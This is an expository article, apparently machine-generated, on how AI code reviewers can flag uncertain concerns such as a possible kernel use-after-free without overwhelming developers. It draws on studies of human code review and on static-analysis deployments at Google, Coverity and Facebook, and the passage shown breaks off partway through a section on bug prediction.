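# How AI code reviewers can report uncertain concerns without causing alert fatigue

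## Code review, warnings and suspicions

In code review, a second person reads a change to a program before it takes effect. Programmers have done this for decades, partly to catch mistakes, and for much of that time they have also run programs that scan code for likely errors. AI systems now review code too. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, and 93% had seen an AI bot comment on changes they review.

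Any reviewer will sometimes think that a piece of code is wrong without being able to show it. Such a concern is a suspicion. A human reviewer can ask the author in person, but an AI reviewer either leaves a written comment or leaves nothing. It also reviews a great many changes, and readers pay less and less attention if they keep finding the comments unhelpful, which is usually called alert fatigue.

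### Pull requests and the people who read them

A pull request is a proposed change to a code base, which its author submits for review before it is merged. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes the usual process. The author creates a branch, a separate line of work on the same code, records changes there and opens a pull request to merge them into the main version. Collaborators see the diff, a listing of the changed lines, and comment on particular lines, while tests and other automatic checks run. The author revises the code in response, and someone merges it when the reviewers agree and the required checks pass. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, achieve the same result by sending patches to public mailing lists.

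The reviewer reads the changed lines, comments where something looks wrong or unclear, and then accepts the change, rejects it or waits for another round. Besides finding defects, Newman and colleagues list improving the code, sharing ownership of it and passing on knowledge as purposes of review. But every comment takes the author's time, because the author has to read it and often has to look something up.

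The diff also leaves out files the author didn't change, and whether a changed function is safe may depend on code in one of them.

### Static analysers and AI reviewers

A static analyser is a program that looks for likely defects in code without running it. It reports each place that matches a rule someone has written. Google gives a Java example in a book chapter about its own analysers. A common way to hash a number is to shift it right by 32 bits and combine the result with the original. This works for a 64-bit number. With a 32-bit number, the code still compiles, but the shift does nothing, so the number cancels itself out and no longer affects the hash. Google's engineers wrote a rule to catch this pattern and fixed 31 occurrences in the company's code while enabling the rule.

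Whoever writes a rule like that knows quite precisely what it covers, but its scope is narrow. Almost all of Google's analysers check one function at a time, because tracking values between functions across billions of lines would require infrastructure that the company had not built.

An AI reviewer gives a language model the change, some surrounding code and written instructions, and the model writes comments in ordinary prose. One such system, Sashiko, reads the patches on the Linux kernel's mailing lists. According to the Linux Foundation's *About Sashiko*, it combines general instructions with separate ones for different parts of the kernel, and its review stages include checks on resource management and concurrency (code in which several things happen at once). Nobody has to write a rule for each bug, and the model can point out when a change does not match its description, which pattern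 matching cannot detect.

*Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), a study that used language models to sort an analyser's warnings at a company, reports that the models can explain their verdicts in plain language. It also found that their outputs vary at random and that they have trouble reasoning over long stretches of code. Models can also be wrong because they lack context. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 32% of respondents said that at least half the time they met AI feedback that was wrong because the model lacked unwritten project knowledge, and 28% said the same of feedback that was wrong because the model lacked code or documentation outside the pull request.

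### Why rare defects make precision hard

A report is a true positive if the defect exists and a false positive if it does not. A defect that the reviewer fails to report is a false negative. Precision is the share of reported concerns that are real defects. Recall is the share of real defects that the reviewer reports. (Google's analyser teams count in a different way and call a report an "effective false positive" if the developer took no positive action on it, even if it was correct.)

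An AI reviewer can find a large share of bugs and still raise many false alarms. The Linux Foundation reports that Sashiko, running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 53.6% of the bugs behind the last 1,000 kernel changes tagged as fixes. This is impressive because human reviewers had let all of those bugs through, but the figure measures only recall, and a reviewer that flagged every line of the kernel would also find 100% of the bugs.

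Precision is harder to achieve than recall when defects are rare. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 changed functions, of which 20 are defective. If it catches 80% of the defective functions and wrongly flags 5% of the 980 sound ones, it produces 16 true reports and 49 false ones. Only 16 of its 65 reports are right, a precision of about 25%.

Write *p* for the share of functions that are defective, *r* for recall and *f* for the share of sound functions that the reviewer flags. Then

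precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

and when *p* is small, the second term at the bottom swamps the first unless *f* is tiny as well. Changing one number at a time shows which of them matter:

| Change to the example | True reports | False reports | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| Reviewer catches all 20 defects | 20 | 49 | 29% |
| Reviewer flags 1% of sound functions | 16 | about 10 | 62% |
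| 200 functions are defective | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| 2 functions are defective | 1.6 | about 50 | 3% |

Flagging fewer sound functions raises precision much more than catching every defect, which barely helps. But 90% precision is hard to reach, since in the original example the reviewer would have to make fewer than two false reports across 980 sound functions.

The 5% is an assumption, and it is probably not too high. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), six AI reviewers rejected between 10.6% and 16.0% of the correct programs in a benchmark, depending on the prompt. At 10.6%, precision in the example falls to about 13%. The true rates are somewhat lower, because many of the rejections were of programs with real defects that the benchmark's labels had missed.

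Overlooking *p* is a common mistake called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, illustrates it with a medical test that is 99% accurate on both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. Axelsson applies the same reasoning to software that monitors computers for break-ins. A small site might log a million events a day, 20 of them belonging to attacks. For two thirds of its alarms to be real, a detector that flags all 20 can also flag only about one harmless event in 100,000. If it flags one in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms are real. Axelsson believes that a security officer would soon learn to ignore every alarm at that rate, even with enough time to investigate them all, but does not test this.

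The problem is less severe in code review, where 20 defects in 1,000 functions is a thousand times the rate of 20 events in a million. But the rate drops again when a reviewer looks for only one kind of defect. For example, *SeRe* (2026), which presents a dataset of security-related review comments, reports that they make up only about 4% of all review comments. Most of them are about memory management or keeping simultaneous tasks from interfering with each other.

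Recall and false alarms also rise together. A reviewer that comments on weaker evidence will catch more of the 20 defective functions and flag more of the 980 sound ones, so how it handles uncertain concerns matters a great deal.

### Confidence, severity and evidence

Most tools give each warning a single level, such as "note", "warning" or "error", which combines information that is better kept separate.

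Confidence is the probability that the reviewer gives to a concern being a real defect. Severity is how much harm the defect would do if it is real, and it is independent of confidence. For example, a reviewer might notice that a payment routine could charge a customer twice if the network drops at the wrong moment, but be unable to tell whether the bank's system would refuse the second charge. The harm would be serious, and the chance might be one in five. By contrast, a debugging message that prints the file name where the line number should go is clearly wrong from the line itself, but at worst it will briefly confuse someone reading the log. If the reviewer labels both concerns "warning", the developer can't tell which to read first. If it labels the double charge "error", the developer will assume that someone has confirmed the defect when nobody has.

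The evidence supporting a concern can range from a resemblance to known bugs to a failing test. It affects the reviewer's confidence but is distinct from it. A reviewer might put the double charge at 20% because the code looks like a bug from another project, or because it read the bank's documentation and found the relevant page ambiguous. The developer's next step is different in the two cases, and they can't work it out from the number alone. The developer can also inspect the evidence instead of taking the 20% on trust.

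Some tools grade confidence and severity separately. CodeQL, GitHub's static analyser, gives its security rules both a precision grade and a severity score, and its release notes show that GitHub adjusts them independently. GitHub lowered one Java rule from high to medium precision because it raised false alarms on hard-coded text. It cut another rule's security severity from 9.3 to 7.3 to match how serious that flaw is in memory-safe languages. Every match inherits its rule's grades. An AI reviewer that writes free-form comments has no such rules, so it would need to grade each concern individually.

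SARIF, the common file format for analyser results, makes it awkward to report a serious but unproven concern. The specification, from the standards body OASIS, gives each result a kind and a severity level. Kinds include "fail", for a problem the tool found, "open", for cases where the tool had too little information to decide, and "review", for cases a person has to decide. Any result that isn't a "fail" must have the level "none". If a tool finds evidence of a catastrophic defect but no proof, it can either report the defect as "open" and lose the severity level, or report it as "fail" and overstate the evidence. The specification explains "open" in terms of tools that try to prove code correct. *Static Analysis Results Interchange Format (SARIF) TC*, OASIS's committee page, dates the finished standard to March 2020.

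### A use-after-free that may not exist

Consider a patch to an operating system kernel. Many tasks run there at once, and to keep them from corrupting shared data, each takes a lock before touching the data and releases it afterwards, while the others wait. The patch adds a function. Its caller passes it a pointer, the memory address of some shared object, and the function does this:

```
lock(&obj_lock);
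obj->state = DONE;
unlock(&obj_lock);
notify(obj->owner);
```

The last line reads the object after the function has released the lock. If another task deletes the object in between, the line reads freed memory, a bug called a use-after-free. The Linux kernel documentation's *Unreliable Guide To Locking* warns that a pointer to a shared object is only sure to be valid while its user holds the lock. Otherwise, other code may delete the object or, worse, put a different one at the same address.

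The guide's remedy is a reference count. Any code that keeps a pointer to the object adds one to a counter inside it and subtracts one when finished, and the code that brings the counter to zero deletes the object. A task that holds a reference can safely keep using the object after releasing the lock, and the guide's corrected code allows callers to do this.

So the same four lines can be correct in one program and a defect in another, depending on whether every caller holds a reference until the function returns. The callers are in files that the patch does not touch. The AI reviewer has matched the patch to a familiar kind of bug without seeing whether every caller keeps the object alive. A static analyser confined to one function would have the same limitation, since it could only flag all code of this shape or none of it.

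The suspicion is sometimes right. In the patch *zram: fix use-after-free in zram_writeback_endio*, Richard Chang (May 2026) traced a crash in a Linux driver to this pattern. One routine released its lock and then used a shared control object to wake a waiting task. Between those steps, the waiting task could find no outstanding work, return, and free the object. Chang proposed waking the task before releasing the lock. Another developer agreed that this would stop the crash but disliked using a lock to keep an object alive, and wanted a reference count even if it made the code somewhat slower.

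The harm can go beyond a crash. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Assisted Bug Hunt Uncovers Linux Kernel 0-Day in net/sched* describes a use-after-free bug, again caused by mismatched locking, that had been in the kernel's network scheduling code for years. On systems with certain settings, it could give an ordinary local user full control of the machine.

For the patch above, severity is high but confidence is low or moderate, because the evidence is a resemblance to known bugs and a reading of one function. If the reviewer comments and every caller holds a reference, the author has to trace all the callers through unfamiliar files to learn that nothing was wrong, and after a few such false alarms may only skim the next comment. If the reviewer stays silent and one caller holds no reference, the patch goes in with a bug that tests will seldom trigger, because two tasks have to collide within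 a very short interval. The bug may surface much later as a crash or as a way for an attacker to get into the machine.

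## What human reviewers find and how they voice doubt

A person reviewing the four-line kernel function would not know whether every caller holds a reference either. They would have to open the other files or ask the author, and reviewers often ask such questions. Researchers have studied these questions and sorted review comments by subject. Possible bugs make up a surprisingly small share of the comments.

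### Functional defects and maintainability issues

Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, studied nine review meetings at a company that makes engineering design software. Mäntylä sat in on the meetings, recorded them and classified the 388 defects the reviewers raised. The study also covers 371 defects from the written logs of 23 student reviews.

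A defect is functional if it may make the software fail when it runs. The other kind, called an evolvability defect or a maintainability issue, makes the code harder to understand or change, or breaks a coding standard. Examples include a misleading variable name and a block of code copied into three places.

About 20% of the findings at the company and 13% of those among the students were functional. After excluding the false alarms in each group, maintainability issues made up 77% of the defects at the company and 85% among the students. One reason for this high share is that the company's developers tried out each feature before asking for a review and the students had run unit tests, so the reviewers never saw the bugs that testing had caught.

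Review comments are an imperfect guide to what a review fixes, because a programmer may ignore a comment or make a change that nobody asked for. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects* (Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues, 2014) therefore compared the code first submitted with the code finally accepted. Among over 30 open-source projects that claimed to review their code, the researchers found only two that reviewed every change: ConQAT, a toolkit for monitoring software quality, and GROMACS, which simulates the motion of molecules. They classified more than 1,400 changes made during review. Between 69% and 81% of these concerned maintainability, depending on the sample. Edits to code comments alone made up about a fifth of all the changes, and new names for variables and functions another tenth.

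The split is close to 75:25 in a company, a university course and two open-source projects, which used different languages and review procedures. But that is a small sample, and people wrote all of the code.

Maintainability issues can slow later work. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an experiment with two systems that did the same things, one of which had worse-structured code. Adding features to that one took 28% longer, and fixing errors took 36% longer. But the harm comes slowly, and a reviewer who points out a confusing name can usually see the problem in the code, so they have much less to be uncertain about than with the use-after-free.

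### Do code reviews find bugs?

In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) surveyed 873 programmers and 165 managers at Microsoft, and 44% of each group gave finding defects as their top reason for reviewing code. They also sorted 570 comments from 200 review discussions. The largest category, at 29%, was code improvements such as removing unused code or making it easier to read. Defects accounted for 14% of the comments, or 78 in all. Of those, 65 concerned logical slips such as a wrong condition in an "if" statement, and five were about security.

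Bacchelli and Bird think the main obstacle is understanding. Programmers in the survey said finding defects requires a better understanding of the change than any other purpose of review, and much more than suggesting improvements. Someone who doesn't know the code can still comment on its formatting. One senior developer had seen quite a few reviews in which a colleague commented on formatting but missed a security problem.

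Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford (2015), in *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*, report similar figures, also from Microsoft. About 15% of review comments point to a possible defect, and at least half are about maintainability. Developers spend an average of six hours a week reviewing, and a change typically waits about a day for all its approvals. They conclude that reviews often don't find functional problems that should block a change, and that teams should be more selective about how they use reviews.

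The title goes further than the evidence. As the blog post Entropic Thoughts' *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* objects, the 15% is a share of comments and says nothing about how many of the bugs reviewers catch. A reviewer who found every bug in a change and also left twenty remarks about naming would have a low share of defect comments. Suppose that a review has four comments on average, and that each has an independent 15% chance of concerning a defect. Then 1 − 0.85⁴, or about 48%, of reviews would contain at least one such comment. (The post says more than half, which is slightly too high.)

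The objection is right because Czerwonka and colleagues did not measure recall, which cannot be calculated from comments alone. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an older estimate that reviews catch 60% of a product's defects, which is consistent with the 15% figure.

What each group counted also affects the result:

| Source | What they counted | Share about function or possible defects |
|---|---|---|
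| Mäntylä and Lassenius, company | Defects, without false alarms | 23% |
| Mäntylä and Lassenius, students | Defects, without false alarms | 15% |
| Beller and colleagues | Changes to the code during review | 19–31% |
| Bacchelli and Bird | Comments, including replies | 14% |
| Czerwonka and colleagues | Comments | About 15% |

The shares are mostly lower for comments, which is what one would expect, since many comments are questions, answers or thanks.

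### What a program could have caught

Programs could find some of what human reviewers find. Gunawardena, Tempero and Blincoe (2022), in *Concerns identified in code review*, sorted 417 concerns from reviews in seven open-source Java projects into 116 types. They judged that a program could detect 157 of the concerns (38%) with no false positives or false negatives. Existing tools would have caught 22%, and the rest needed only simple new rules.

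The most common type of concern was a stray space at the end of a line, which reviewers pointed out 22 times. A program could have found all 61 concerns about the code's appearance, but only 2 of the 59 about logic and functionality.

The standard is strict, and the researchers had rule-based tools in mind. A language model can raise many of the remaining 62% if its users accept that it will sometimes be wrong. Still, an AI reviewer that reported only what it was sure of could comment on every stray space but would have to leave out nearly everything that affects what the software does.

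### Which comments authors find useful

Human comments are often unhelpful too. According to Czerwonka and colleagues, code authors find only 33% of comments useful when they come from reviewers new to that part of the code. This rises to about 67% by a reviewer's third review of the same part, and by the fourth it matches the project's long-term average. Comments also become less useful as changes get larger, noticeably from about 20 files.

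Bacchelli and Bird's survey suggests why. In it, 91% of the programmers said that unfamiliar files take longer to review, and 82% said that reviewers who know the files give different feedback, which respondents described as deeper and more likely to expose subtle defects. One respondent wrote about reviewing familiar code, "I can be more insistent on it."

So a team that takes on a new reviewer can expect two out of three comments to be of little use at first, but the rate improves within a few reviews as the newcomer learns the code. An AI reviewer that starts every review from nothing would stay at a newcomer's level unless someone supplied the project knowledge that Newman and colleagues' respondents often found missing.

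### How reviewers voice doubt

*Information Needs in Contemporary Code Review* (Pascarella, Spadini and colleagues, 2018) identifies seven kinds of information that reviewers need, based on an analysis of 900 comments from three open-source projects. One is where else the program uses the methods and variables in the change, which is what the reviewer of the kernel patch needs to know.

In *Confusion in Code Reviews*, Ebert, Castor and colleagues (2019) asked developers how often they felt confused, which the survey defined as any uncertainty or failure to understand. About 41% felt confused at least half the time when reviewing code, compared with 12% when others reviewed theirs. These percentages are rough, because only 54 people answered and the response rate among the Android developers emailed was 0.45%. But the researchers also examined 307 review comments that expressed confusion,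 and most of the reasons they identified appeared in both the survey and the comments. The most common reason was that the author had not explained why the change was needed. Unfamiliar code and uncertainty about how the system behaves were also common.

Confused reviewers most often ask for information, which the survey answers mention 36 times. The answers mention studying the code or its documentation 28 times, discussing the matter elsewhere 12 times and testing the change only five times, although a test could sometimes settle the matter without taking any of the code author's time.

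Some reviewers approve changes that confuse them without saying so. Blind approval comes up eight times among the effects of confusion, and one respondent blamed it for serious bugs in released software. *Understanding Confusion in Code Reviews* (Ebert, 2019), a set of slides on this research, includes an example of a reviewer who gave an Android change the top approving vote while admitting to not really understanding why a class had moved. That reviewer recorded the doubt, but others don't, so the absence of a comment is weak evidence that a human reviewer had no suspicion.

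Questions in code reviews are a poor guide to how unsure the reviewer is. In *Communicative Intention in Code Review Questions* (2018), Ebert and colleagues classified 499 questions from Android reviews by purpose. They found that 49% were requests for information, 40% were suggestions or requests for a change, and 8% expressed an attitude such as criticism or surprise.

A reviewer who asks "When can this be null?" doesn't know the answer and wants information that the author may have. But another reviewer asked, "Do you really want to return the address of a local variable here?" A local variable's memory can be reused as soon as the function returns, so code that later reads from that address may get different data. This reviewer was probably quite sure the code was wrong and phrased the comment as a question out of politeness or exasperation.

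Politeness makes real doubt hard to detect automatically. In *Confusion Detection in Code Reviews* (2017), Ebert, Castor and colleagues classified 800 comments by hand and trained simple programs to recognise the confused ones. According to Ebert's slides, one program found 94% of the confused general comments on a change, but only 21% of the comments it flagged were confused. Another program found only 19% of the confused comments, but 88% of those it flagged were confused. The slides list suggestions and politeness among the comments that expressed no confusion. A current language model would probably do better, but it would still have to estimate how sure the reviewer was from wording the reviewer may have softened to be polite.

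### What the questions achieve

Respondents in the confusion survey mostly described negative effects. They mentioned delay 31 times, and extra discussion and worse reviews 11 times each. Only one mentioned finding a better solution. The respondents attributed these effects to confusion itself, which most of them try to resolve by asking questions.

Beller and colleagues found that 7% and 9% of review suggestions in the two ConQAT samples led to no change. In GROMACS it was 35%, and the author and reviewer had agreed to drop those suggestions. The researchers thought that ConQAT's reviews were stricter and more attentive to detail, so the difference may reflect the two teams' habits more than the quality of the suggestions.

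A review comment can be useful even if it leads to no code change. Suppose the kernel reviewer asks whether every caller holds a reference, and the author replies that they all do and names the place where each one takes it. The code stays the same, but the reviewer now has a reason to approve the patch, and anyone who later wonders about those four lines can find the answer in the discussion. This question would count as a failure under a resolution rate, which is the share of comments followed by a change to the code they point at.

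The question was worth asking because the reviewer couldn't easily find the answer, the author probably could, and a wrong guess might have let in a serious bug. But the author had to write a reply, and would soon resent the same question on patches where the answer was obvious.

Comments might also help indirectly, by making authors look at their code again. Beller and colleagues found that 10–22% of the changes made during review did not come from a comment, and ConQAT's developers said that these were nearly always the author's own idea. Such changes appeared only where a reviewer's comment had also led to a change. The researchers suggested that comments may prompt authors to reflect, but did not investigate further. A simpler explanation is that when the reviewer accepts a change at once, the author has no second round in which to improve anything.

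### What an AI reviewer inherits from human comments

Old review comments are an obvious choice for training an AI reviewer and for judging one. Both uses carry over the mix of subjects that human reviewers comment on.

If a benchmark contains 100 human comments, 75 about maintainability and 25 about functional defects, an AI reviewer that reproduces only the maintainability comments scores 75%, while one that finds only the 25 bugs scores 25%. If the second reviewer also finds five real bugs that the human reviewers missed, the benchmark counts them as false alarms because no human comment matches them. Scoring the two kinds of comment separately would keep maintainability from dominating the result, but somebody would still have to check the unmatched comments to identify the real bugs.

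The human comments are not all correct either. In an earlier study by Siy and Votta, which Mäntylä and Lassenius discuss, 22% of the findings from code inspections were false positives. A benchmark that treats every human comment as a right answer would reward an AI reviewer for repeating such false positives. Many comments also raise no concern. Of 100 that Gunawardena and colleagues picked at random, only 29 raised one.

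Bugs like the use-after-free are especially rare in these collections. Mäntylä and Lassenius found no timing defects, because the code in their reviews did only one thing at a time. Gunawardena and colleagues found one concurrency concern among 417, and no security concerns. Language models are also trained on code, documentation and bug reports, so they may well recognise such a bug. But further training on ordinary review comments would give them far more examples of people asking for a better name than of people asking what else might free an object.

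Models don't reproduce human questions faithfully, either. Kazemi, Lamothe and McIntosh (2025), in *Interrogative Comments Posed by Review Comment Generators*, compared human and machine questions on code from Gerrit, an open-source review tool. About 40% of the comments with which people opened a discussion were questions. In a sample of these, 63% were suggestions and 23% requested information or an explanation. GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA2, two language models that are now old, used questions very differently:

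| Purpose of the question | Human reviewers | GPT-4 Turbo | LLaMA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest something | 63% | 14% | 14% |
| Request information | 23% | 73% | 84% |
| Raise a hypothetical case | 5% | 13% | 0% |
| Make a rhetorical point | 9% | 0% | 2% |

The models also asked what a piece of code was for much more often than human reviewers did. About 2% of the human questions were about this, compared with 14% of GPT-4 Turbo's and 16% of LLaMA2's. This is unsurprising because the researchers gave the models only a fragment of each change, and a person with so little context would have asked the same thing. Newer models with access to the whole code base could look up many of the answers themselves.

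Kazemi and colleagues recommend giving machine-written questions a lower priority than technical comments. They make a partial exception for error handling, which accounted for 14% of GPT-4 Turbo's questions and 20% of LLaMA2's, but only 3% of the human reviewers'. The models' questions about error handling covered pertinent points that human reviewers tended to pass over, and an AI reviewer trained to match the human mix of questions more closely would produce fewer of them.

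## Why developers stop acting on warnings

Companies have been trying for more than twenty years to get programmers to act on warnings from static analysers, and several have published frank accounts of their failures. The same people now read comments from AI reviewers.

Alert fatigue is the decline in people's response to warnings after they have seen many that weren't worth their attention. A developer who ignores the first warning they ever see doesn't have alert fatigue. They may have been busy, or they may not have understood the warning. Cutting false alarms should reduce fatigue, but it won't help developers understand an unclear comment.

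### What developers dislike about analysers

Johnson, Song and colleagues (2013), in *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?*, interviewed 20 developers. Sixteen were professionals at a large company, and the rest were graduate students who had worked in industry. Most of them also tried out an analyser during the interview and explained aloud what they were doing. All 20 thought such tools were beneficial, but most had complaints:

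| Subject | Developers with praise | Developers with complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the results | 10 | 19 |
| Customising the tool | 3 | 17 |
| Fitting the tool into their work | 7 | 15 |
| The output, including false positives | 7 | 14 |
| Using the tool in a team | 7 | 9 |

More participants complained about understanding the results than about the output itself, a category that includes false positives. One developer's tool had flagged a way of signalling errors in Python, but he couldn't find out why it was bad or what to do instead. Some participants thought false positives and long lists would bother them less if the tools presented the results better. One had scrolled through a long list from FindBugs, a free Java analyser, which looked like "a bunch of junk to sift through" without any context.

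Participants also wanted more ways to respond to a warning. They could often switch off a whole category of warnings, but one participant was afraid of forgetting to switch it back on. Another wanted to record a judgement, for example that a warning was harmless now but would matter under certain conditions. Such a note on the suspected use-after-free in the kernel patch would help whoever adds the next caller.

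The counts are rough because the study had so few participants, and all of them had used analysers before. They also measure only complaints, and a developer may complain about a tool but keep using it.

### True reports that look false

*A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (2010) is Coverity's account of what it learned from selling a code analyser. The company began selling it in 2002 and had about 700 customers by the end of 2009. Its staff showed potential customers the bugs in their own code, often on the day of the first run, so they heard the objections in person.

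Some programmers rejected correct reports. One was shown code that used memory after freeing it (a use-after-free) and replied that it was fine because "there is no malloc call between the free and use". Malloc is the function C programs use to request memory, and the programmer assumed that freed memory keeps its contents until the program requests more. It often does, which is one reason these bugs are hard to notice. Coverity's engineers came across one in a popular Microsoft compiler, which normally worked because the freed memory still held the old data. It crashed under a debugger, where the system overwrites freed memory with junk.

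Other customers agreed that a bug was real but didn't care. When asked what would happen if the program hit it, one shrugged and said the program would crash and they would get a call.

Users commonly labelled a report false when they didn't understand it, though few were as badly mistaken as the programmer with the use-after-free. For many years Coverity left out checks for concurrency errors because the errors were hard to explain to many users, even though they were fairly easy to find.

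Coverity's engineers report that when more than about 30% of reports are false, people start to ignore the tool, and true bugs get lost among the false ones. Because people trust the tool less, they label complicated bugs false, which lowers their trust further. The engineers had seen this cycle begin with true reports that people misunderstood, so even perfect precision would not always prevent it. They aimed for less than 20% false positives in their established checks, and usually preferred reducing false positives to finding more bugs.

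They also found that the first few reports mattered far more than later ones. If the first three or so were false, people tended to dismiss the whole tool.

To check a report, a user has to repeat the analyser's reasoning by hand, so each extra step makes a misunderstanding more likely. But users never see the reasoning that suppresses a false report, so it adds no work for them. Coverity therefore made its methods for suppressing false reports much more elaborate than those of the research tool it grew out of, and dropped some checks that demanded too much of users. An AI reviewer could do the same. It might trace every caller of a kernel function to rule out a use-after-free, but if it reports the bug, it should point to one caller that fails to hold a reference.

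Customers also wanted the same results from one run to the next, even when the code or the tool had changed. Coverity tried to keep changes in its results below 5% per release and banned random methods. Consistency is a problem for AI reviewers because language models' outputs vary at random. If a reviewer raises a concern about the first version of a pull request but not the second, and the relevant code hasn't changed, the author has reason to doubt both reviews.

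This is one company's experience, and its engineers warn against drawing lessons from a single case. The 30% figure is their impression of when trouble starts. They also judged who was right in arguments about their own product.

### Google's three attempts with FindBugs

Google tried three times to make FindBugs part of its programmers' normal work. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) describes all three attempts as failures.

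In 2006, Google began running FindBugs every night on all its Java code and listing the results on an internal web page. The tool found hundreds of bugs, but few people looked at the page. They had no reason to visit it during their usual work, and it was hard to tell new warnings from old ones.

A small team then sorted the new warnings by hand and filed bug reports for the most important. In May 2009, hundreds of engineers spent a week on the backlog:

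| Stage | Warnings | Share of those reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| FindBugs reported | 9,473 | |
| Engineers reviewed | 3,954 | 100% |
| Engineers filed a bug report | 1,746 | 44% |
| Engineers fixed the code | 640 | 16% |

Sadowski and colleagues conclude that many of the warnings were about real bugs that weren't worth fixing. Alert fatigue explains this poorly, because these engineers had set aside time to read warnings and still left most of the code unchanged.

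The third attempt was the most like a modern AI reviewer. Google ran FindBugs on each proposed change and posted the warnings as review comments, which developers could filter by FindBugs's confidence in each result. Google dropped this in 2011 when it replaced its review tool. By then developers had lost trust in FindBugs because of all the reports they saw no reason to act on. Because developers set their own filters, two people could also see different warnings on the same code. *Tricorder* (Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, 2015) adds that the results were often late or out of date. In 2014, only 35 developers at Google ran FindBugs from the command line, and 20 of them ran it just once.

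### Effective false positives

Google's next platform, Tricorder, runs many analysers on each change and shows their results in code review. Its team counts "effective false positives", meaning reports on which developers took no positive action. This includes correct reports that a developer doesn't understand and doesn't act on, but excludes incorrect reports that lead a developer to make the code more readable.

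Counting ignored warnings is reasonable for a team that wants developers to keep reading its comments, since a warning that seems pointless annoys them even if it is correct. But the count doesn't measure how often an analyser is right. It also goes up when a developer ignores a correct warning about a use-after-free and leaves the bug in the code.

Google allows a check to appear in code review if fewer than 10% of its reports are effective false positives, and a check that stops code from compiling must have none. Google shows no ordinary compiler warnings for Java and C++, because its C++ compiler team found that developers ignored them.

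According to a footnote in the 2018 article, the first author chose the 10% limit "somewhat arbitrarily", though it later seemed to suit developers. The 2015 paper describes it as matching Coverity's limit, but Coverity's own account gives a target of 20%. So 10% has worked at one company, mostly for simple checks that match patterns in code.

Before launching a check, the Tricorder team runs it on existing code and examines a sample of the results by hand. After that, the team relies on buttons. A reviewer can click "Please fix" to ask the author to deal with a comment, the author can click to apply a suggested fix, and either can click "Not useful". If *N*, *P* and *A* are the numbers of "Not useful", "Please fix" and "Apply fix" clicks, then

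not-useful rate = *N* / (*N* + *P* + *A*)

If 10% of the clicks on an analyser's warnings are "Not useful", the analyser goes on probation and its owners have to show progress. Above 25%, the team may switch it off immediately, though it usually works with the owners to fix it. In early 2018, developers clicked "Not useful" about 250 times a day, "Please fix" more than 5,000 times and "Apply fix" about 3,000 times, so about 3% of these clicks were "Not useful".

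The formula leaves out every comment on which nobody clicked, so it doesn't measure the share of effective false positives. Sadowski and colleagues (2015) report that Tricorder produced about 93,000 results on an average day, of which 716 got a "Please fix" click and 48 a "Not useful" click. Tricorder hid most of the others by default because they were on lines the developer hadn't changed, but the team couldn't measure how many results people saw. The researchers consider the clicks a good sign of annoyance, but they are less reliable as a sign of fatigue, since a developer who has stopped reading the comments won't click on anything.

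Still, the button exposed problems that checking the reports for correctness would have missed. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* describes a check for calls that passed too many arguments to a text-formatting function. About once a week, a developer complained that the warning was wrong, but it was right each time. The developers were using placeholders that the function didn't support. The team rewrote the message to say which placeholder worked, and the complaints stopped.

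Google can switch off one noisy check and keep the rest. An AI reviewer has no separate checks, so its owners would first have to group its comments by type to find out which type was annoying developers.

The Tricorder team also removed severity ratings and personal settings, although 17 of the 20 developers interviewed by Johnson and colleagues had complained about customisation. Objective-C programmers had been using their settings to hide all the results of a style checker meant for C++. Once they could no longer hide the results, they reported the problem, and the team discovered that the checker was running on the wrong language.

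### Infer, overnight and during review

Facebook's analyser Infer looks for likely crashes, memory errors and concurrency bugs, and can track values across functions and files. At first, Facebook ran it nightly on its whole Android code base. The Infer team reviewed the results and assigned 20 to 30 to the developers who seemed best placed to fix them. The team believed fewer than 20% of its reports were false, but the developers fixed almost none.

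The team then ran Infer on each change when a developer submitted it for review, and posted any new problems as comments. Developers fixed over 70% of these problems, although the analysis and its false-positive rate had not changed.

Facebook's developers said that to act on a report about old code, they have to put aside their current work and remember how the old code fits together, whereas in code review the author is already thinking about the change. They also said it is hard to find the right person to fix an old bug, because whoever wrote it may have moved to another project or left. In code review, the right person is usually the author of the change that introduces the bug. Comments have to arrive during the review to have these advantages, so Infer aims to finish within 15 to 20 minutes.

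The bugs may also have been different. The overnight run covered code already in use, and testing or user complaints would have exposed many of its worst bugs. Google's engineers call this a survivor effect. In their survey, developers considered 74% of problems real when the compiler reported them, but only 21% when the same kinds of problem turned up in code already checked in.

Facebook didn't assign bugs to the two methods at random, so nobody can tell how much of the rise in the fix rate, from near zero to 70%, came from the timing of the warnings. But false alarms can't explain why developers ignored the list, because at least four-fifths of it was correct. Alert fatigue can't explain it either, because this was Infer's first deployment.

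Infer's results also suggest that Coverity was too pessimistic about concurrency. A data race occurs when two tasks use the same memory at once and at least one writes to it. In the year to March 2018, Facebook developers fixed over 2,500 problems found by Infer's race detector. They had good reason to pay attention because they were converting the Android app to run several tasks at once. An AI reviewer can therefore report some bugs like the use-after-free, at least when the readers work on concurrent code and the comment comes during review.

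Facebook accepts more false positives for security and privacy, where missing a bug can do serious harm. One of its analysers can send security findings to an on-call engineer, who decides whether to comment on the change, so the author doesn't have to read the false ones.

### Files marked as bug-prone

FindBugs and Infer report specific problems at specific places in the code. *Does Bug Prediction Support Human Developers?* (Lewis, Lin and colleagues, 2013) tested a vaguer warning at Google, which marked files as likely to contain bugs without saying what the bugs might be. This is the closest early test of what happens when a reviewer reports a suspicion without identifying a problem.

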